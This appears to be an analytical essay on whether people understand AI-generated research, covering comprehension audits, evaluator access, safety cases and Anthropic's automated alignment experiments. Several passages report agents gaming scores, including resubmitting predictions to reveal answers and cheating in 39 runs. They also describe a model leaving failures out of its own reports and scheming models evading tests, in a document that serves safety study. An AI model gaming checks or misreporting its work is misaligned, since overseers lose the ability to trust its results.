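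Another objection is that audits will turn researchers into scapegoats. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame for a system they couldn't really control. A researcher whose manager expects her to deliver three times as many results may have no realistic chance of understanding them all. Bodkin and colleagues therefore make understanding a collective responsibility, keep audit results out of performance reviews and forbid retaliation. They also assign the remedy for a failure to an executive, who, unlike the researcher, can reduce the workload. But her colleagues will know whose meeting stopped the release, and no rule can prevent them from resenting it.

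A company that fails an audit and stops work for a month loses ground to its rivals, so it may be tempted to relax the grading or give longer notice. Bodkin and colleagues hope that publishing the results will discourage this, and note that companies also compete to appear safe. They think the strongest protection would be a law requiring the audits at all the competing companies. That seems right, because the companies under the most pressure to skip reading also have the most to lose from a pause.

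### Who the auditors depend on

An auditor who needs a company's money or permission may be reluctant to fail its staff. When METR reviewed the survey, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it did not veto or redact anything. METR called the arrangement a pilot and said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future.

No AI company appears to have run a comprehension audit or announced a pilot of one since Bodkin and colleagues published their proposal, but some have given outside evaluators much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. The team has company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*,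 which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's assessments and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

A comprehension audit depends on staff being willing to admit to an outsider that they don't understand something, and they are less likely to do so if they fear for their jobs. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A month before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside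 evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

Access during development would make comprehension audits practical. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who see only the finished model arrive too late, because incidents such as the one at Hugging Face arise earlier. Apollo hopes to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument applies even more to auditing people, because they forget what they knew when they approved something.

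So far, neither company has committed to testing what its staff understand. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. That is a sensible aim if the company understands them well, but if its researchers have accepted work that none of them can explain, an evaluator could match their understanding and still know very little.

### Is AI review enough?

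Bodkin and colleagues argue that people should have to understand AI research until somebody makes a strong safety case for automating it completely. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Some researchers want full automation, with AI systems checking each other's work. If this were safe, nobody would need to be audited on their understanding, but Bodkin and colleagues say nobody has shown that it is.

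A supporter of AI review could answer that nobody has shown that human understanding is enough either. People who can explain their work still make mistakes. The engineer who discarded an odd test run, for example, passed the audit anyway. The auditors would also rely on AI to get through hundreds of agent runs in about 45 hours. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) examines how far the investigators of the Hugging Face incident could trust such help.

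AI review may also change how people behave. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports on a survey by TestMu AI, a software testing company. In it, 29% of teams that used one model to judge another's code said they shipped code they didn't understand, compared with 15% of other teams. This could mean that people stop reading code once a model reads it for them. It could equally mean that teams with too much code to read turn to AI judges.

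The better argument for human understanding is that an AI reviewer has to guess at whatever the request left unclear, so someone on the team still has to know what they wanted to find out. As automated checks improve, a company could reasonably expect its staff to know less about how the code works, but it should keep asking them to explain the code's purpose and the evidence.

A company could test how much understanding matters by comparing contributions that passed its audits with those that failed, counting the defects later found in each group and recording how long people took to fix them. It would have to search equally hard for defects in both groups. If the defect counts and repair times turned out the same, the audits would not be worth doing. The company would have to run this test as a pilot in which failing an audit had no binding consequences, because otherwise teams would study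 the failed contributions before anyone could make the comparison.

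## Whether the loss falls harder on safety research

There are reasons to expect safety research to lose a larger share of its value than capabilities research when the same amount of work goes unread in each. Suppose any result is worth 10 points to a company if somebody understands it. If an unread capabilities result is still worth 9 points and an unread safety result only 6, the capabilities result has lost 10% of its value and the safety result 40%.

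Whether the loss falls harder on safety research is a separate question from whether safety research is harder to automate. Chan and colleagues suggest that automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, for instance when AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour. Even if agents were equally good at both, unread safety results could still lose more of their value than unread capabilities results. The difficulty of measuring safety matters here too, because someone who hasn't followed a piece of work has little besides its measurements to judge it by.

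### Errors that look like success

Suppose a safety researcher at the company that ran the near-copies experiment wants to know whether its newest model lies about its own work. An agent writes 200 tasks, has the model do each one and report on it, and uses another model to flag false reports. According to the agent's summary, 1% of the reports were false, compared with 6% for the previous model. But the flagging model detects only false statements, and the newest model now mostly leaves out what went wrong instead of lying about it.

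A faulty data filter usually makes the trained model worse, and the lower score gives somebody a reason to investigate. But a faulty lie detector usually finds fewer lies, and one that never flagged anything would give every model a perfect score. The team was hoping to find few lies, so it has less reason to look for a fault.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, trace this problem to what each field can measure. A capabilities team can usually train a model, measure the ability it cares about and adjust the training. A safety team wants to know whether a model would cause serious harm if it had the chance, but can't safely test this directly. The team has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't safely wait for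 later work to expose mistakes, as it does in most fields, because a company that believes an overly optimistic assessment may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

Errors in capabilities research can look like success too, as when test questions leak into the training data and raise the score. Ordinary use also exposes some of the failures that safety tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a model for long tasks saw it fail in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and later restored limited access.

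Using a model is more likely to reveal its common failures than its rare ones. If a model did something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 tasks of internal use would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. People find other weaknesses by looking for them. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October after adding safeguards. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system (Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

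Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' intentions are frequently explicit in their written reasoning. The argument is therefore stronger for future models than for today's.

### Scores, experiments and arguments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number. Ordinary empirical science also requires judgement about which experiments to run and what the results mean, but further experiments can test those judgements. In conceptual research, people can evaluate a conclusion only by thinking and arguing about it, at least until they have had to act on it. The table gives invented examples.

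| How people judge the work | Capabilities research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| By a score | Does a filter raise accuracy on six tests? | Does a training method reduce flattery on a benchmark? |
| By further experiments | Why did a training run become unstable? | Why does a model misreport its work on long tasks? |
| By thinking it through | Which abilities should the company aim for next? | Is the evidence good enough to start the next training run? |

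A team that doesn't read a scored result still has the score, and if it doesn't read an ordinary experiment, it still has a conclusion it could test again. But people can evaluate an argument only by following it, so an unread argument gives them almost nothing to rely on. If a larger share of safety research than of capabilities research consists of such arguments, safety research will lose more when work goes unread.

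Safety and capabilities research overlap a good deal. Carlsmith considers much alignment research to be ordinary empirical science, about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology, and points out that capabilities researchers also have to interpret data and choose between experiments. But he thinks a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one accurate assessment of the risk.

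Bowkis and colleagues argue that this step can go wrong even when every piece of evidence is sound. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues aims of its own. Agents then run ten tests, and the model passes all of them. A model that isn't scheming would pass every test, while a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so the team should lower its estimate from 20% to about 0.02%.

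Now suppose that all ten tests assume that a scheming model would reveal its aims in its written reasoning. There is a 10% chance that this is false, in which case a scheming model passes every test. Its chance of passing all ten is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 10.1%

and the team should lower its estimate only to about 2.5%, which is a hundred times higher than before. Another 90 clean tests of the same kind would barely change it. The team could make progress by investigating the assumption, but someone first has to notice that all the tests share it. A person who reads ten accurate summaries may not.

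A capabilities team has a simpler way to combine results. If agents report ten improvements, the team can train a model with all ten and measure the total gain. This may be expensive, but it doesn't require anyone to work out how the ten results are related.

### Confidence that somebody can defend

If an agent finds a setting that makes training 3% cheaper, the company saves the money whether or not anyone understands why. Some safety research is useful in the same way. A training method that makes a model less prone to flattery improves the model even if nobody has read about how it works. But companies also use safety research to decide whether to go ahead with something, and for that they need people who have good reason to be confident in the decision.

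In August 2026, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run while it studied its models' behavior and checked its safeguards with smaller runs and evaluations. In late September, it proposed a way to make a safety case for training a new model. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thought it would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried out all of it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and said a model needs a safety review before each new stage of development or deployment. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases but give it "greater confidence" to proceed.

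Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured arguments that are also "defensible". Suppose agents write a 400-page safety case in which every claim is correct, and the reviewers read only a summary. The model may be safe, but the reviewers couldn't defend the argument, and their confidence would depend on trusting the agents. If the agents are earlier versions of the model under review, the reviewers come close to assuming what the safety case is supposed to establish.

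Reviewers ought to understand any result that a safety case depends on before they approve anything. For these results, p (the chance of having to understand a result later) should therefore be close to 1 in the rule for skipping reviews. Skipping the reading then saves no time if k is above 1. If complete logs bring k below 1, the reading can wait, but only until the safety review.

People can reasonably trust many things they don't understand. Airline passengers can't explain why a wing holds, but they can rely on engineers and inspectors who can. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating research and evaluating the process that produced it. A team might reasonably trust an unread result if somebody has checked hundreds of similar results from the same agent and found them right. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that when people can't reliably judge the hardest tasks, they also can't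 check directly whether an agent's good record on easier tasks carries over to the hardest ones.

### Closing a performance gap

Two Anthropic experiments show how much people can learn from measurements of automated safety research. In the April 2026 experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The agents had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Both models were small and freely available, and the main task was to predict which of two chat responses was better. The researchers scored each method as follows:

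performance gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent hours in total and about $18,000. The difference is very large, although the comparison somewhat favours the agents because they could invent new methods and submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

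The best method also worked on other problems, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method worked in mathematics but made the results worse in coding. The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that they elicited the model's judgements too crudely, but they observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents started with.

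Anthropic's shorter account, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), calls the method in this last test the agents' "most effective". According to the technical post, the tested method had recovered 78% of the gap, while a different method had recovered 97%. Someone who read only the shorter account would therefore conclude that the best method had failed at production scale, but the technical post reports no test of that method at that scale.

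The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one ignored the weak model and chose the most common answer to each question, which was usually right. In coding, agents ran the programs instead of learning to predict whether they worked. Others changed a single prediction and resubmitted, so that a higher score would reveal the correct answer. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data even did well on test questions of a different kind, which researchers often use to expose such shortcuts.

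The scores let the researchers pick out promising methods quickly, but someone still had to look at how each method worked. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than coming up with the methods would have. They expect this to change if people reward agents only for results, and they suggest training agents to make their work easier to follow.

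The same tricks would inflate scores in capabilities research, so they are not evidence that safety research suffers more. The fields differ in how well people can check the results. Anthropic could run the production test because it had a way to score the results on Sonnet 4. If a future model knew more than any of its supervisors, they might have no correct answers to compare its answers with.

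### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, which they define as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour, receive its scores on three to five benchmarks and try again. Each benchmark score measured how far the method had moved the model towards perfect behaviour:

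share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. If a method closed 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 50%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by exploiting one benchmark and ignoring the others. The researchers also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

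The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. Reward hacking means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, on Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations. When agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

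Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably benefited from some luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

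Across all runs, the agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for people to check by rerunning them. So before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the results. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the paper described the code accurately. After the runs, another check found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In most of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 became the reported method for any problem.

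The monitors that approved the code ran on the same model as the agents, so they may have shared some blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not.

This experiment is the best evidence against the claim that safety research suffers more. When people know which failure they want to fix and can measure it in several ways, they can probably judge an unread safety method about as well as an unread capabilities improvement. They can't do this for a failure that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They also expect some failures to appear only after days of work, which would slow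 each experiment and could leave alignment improving more slowly than capabilities.

In an early trial on a more powerful model, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of improving an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. These figures come from the Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on, so they are weaker evidence than results from a separate test. Before releasing a model based on such a score, a company would need to know what kinds of misbehaviour the audit misses.

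### Reasons to doubt the difference

Capabilities teams can lose a lot by not understanding their work. Chan and colleagues describe monitoring a large training run as tricky because people rely on rules of thumb and intervene as problems arise. Suppose a run costs $1 million a day and becomes unstable in its third week. If the team understands the 40 changes it has made since the last run, it may immediately suspect two or three of them. If agents made the changes and nobody read them, five days of searching would cost $5 million. A company would lose far less from a wrong safety result that nobody relied on, although the capabilities team at least knows that something is wrong.

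Unread safety work can also increase people's understanding. Carlsmith argues that automated empirical research could improve interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and other methods people use to evaluate everything else. A tool that finds hidden misbehaviour can be useful even if nobody has read its code, as long as people have tested it on cases where they know the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new results that people could examine closely. Carlsmith also expects evaluation problems to slow capabilities research, which would give companies a commercial reason to develop such methods.

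Safety teams may read more of what their agents produce, because their job is to worry about this kind of risk. If they do, they will lose less understanding in practice. The claim that the loss falls harder on safety research could still be true, because it compares equal amounts of unread work.

### Two sets of a hundred unread results

Suppose a company's agents produce 100 capabilities results and 100 safety results. Nobody reads any of them, and five in each set are wrong. The table shows what happens to one error from each set.

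| Stage | The data filter removes legal contracts | The honesty test misses omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Next experiments | Small models do worse on legal text, if anyone tests it | Other agents use the test and report honest models |
| Next large model | Scores on legal questions are disappointing | The model passes its safety review |
| Internal use | Staff notice that the model confuses contract terms | Staff notice an omission only if they check the work themselves |
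| Public use | Customers complain | Customers rely on incomplete reports |

As an invented example, suppose each capabilities error has a 50% chance of surfacing in any given month, and each safety error a 10% chance. Capabilities errors would then last two months on average, and safety errors ten. After six months, the capabilities team will probably have found all five of its errors, while the safety team will still have between two and three undiscovered on average.

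Five capabilities errors that last two months each add up to 10 months of undiscovered error, and five safety errors that last ten months each add up to 50. On these assumptions, the safety team would have to read 80 of its 100 results and catch every error in them to match the capabilities team's total with none of its results read.

Some errors in capabilities research would take longer to surface than errors in safety research. If an agent wrongly reports that a setting will remain stable in a training run a hundred times larger, the claim is expensive to test, and the error may go unnoticed until the company pays for the large run. If the agent wrongly reports that a method reduces flattery, a hidden benchmark could expose the error the same afternoon. When a company decides what to read, it should therefore consider how soon an error in each result would surface and what would happen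 before then, rather than which team requested the work.

### Measurements that would settle the question

To compare the two fields, a company would need to measure three things in each: how many defects careful readers find in a random sample of unread results, how long those defects had gone unnoticed, and how well the people responsible for the work can explain it.

The samples may have to be large. If 5% of capabilities results and 10% of safety results contained errors, the company would need to read about 430 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At two hours per result, that is roughly 1,700 hours of reading. If the error rate in safety research were 20%, about 75 of each would be enough.

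The company would need to compare how long errors last as well as how common they are, because safety errors could be just as common as capabilities errors but last much longer. It would have to include errors that turned up only in the random sample. The errors people had already found would leave out the most persistent ones, which would make safety errors in particular seem more short-lived than they are. If errors in the two fields lasted equally long and did about the same harm, the argument that safety errors look like success would be much weaker.

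Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear whether AI was raising productivity equally on safety teams and other teams. They recommended that companies track their progress in automating safety research and other research separately. Chan and colleagues and Bodkin and colleagues pointed out a lack of data on escaped errors and staff understanding, and these data are missing for both kinds of research. The figures for the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic and the number of agent workdays at OpenAI each combine the two kinds.
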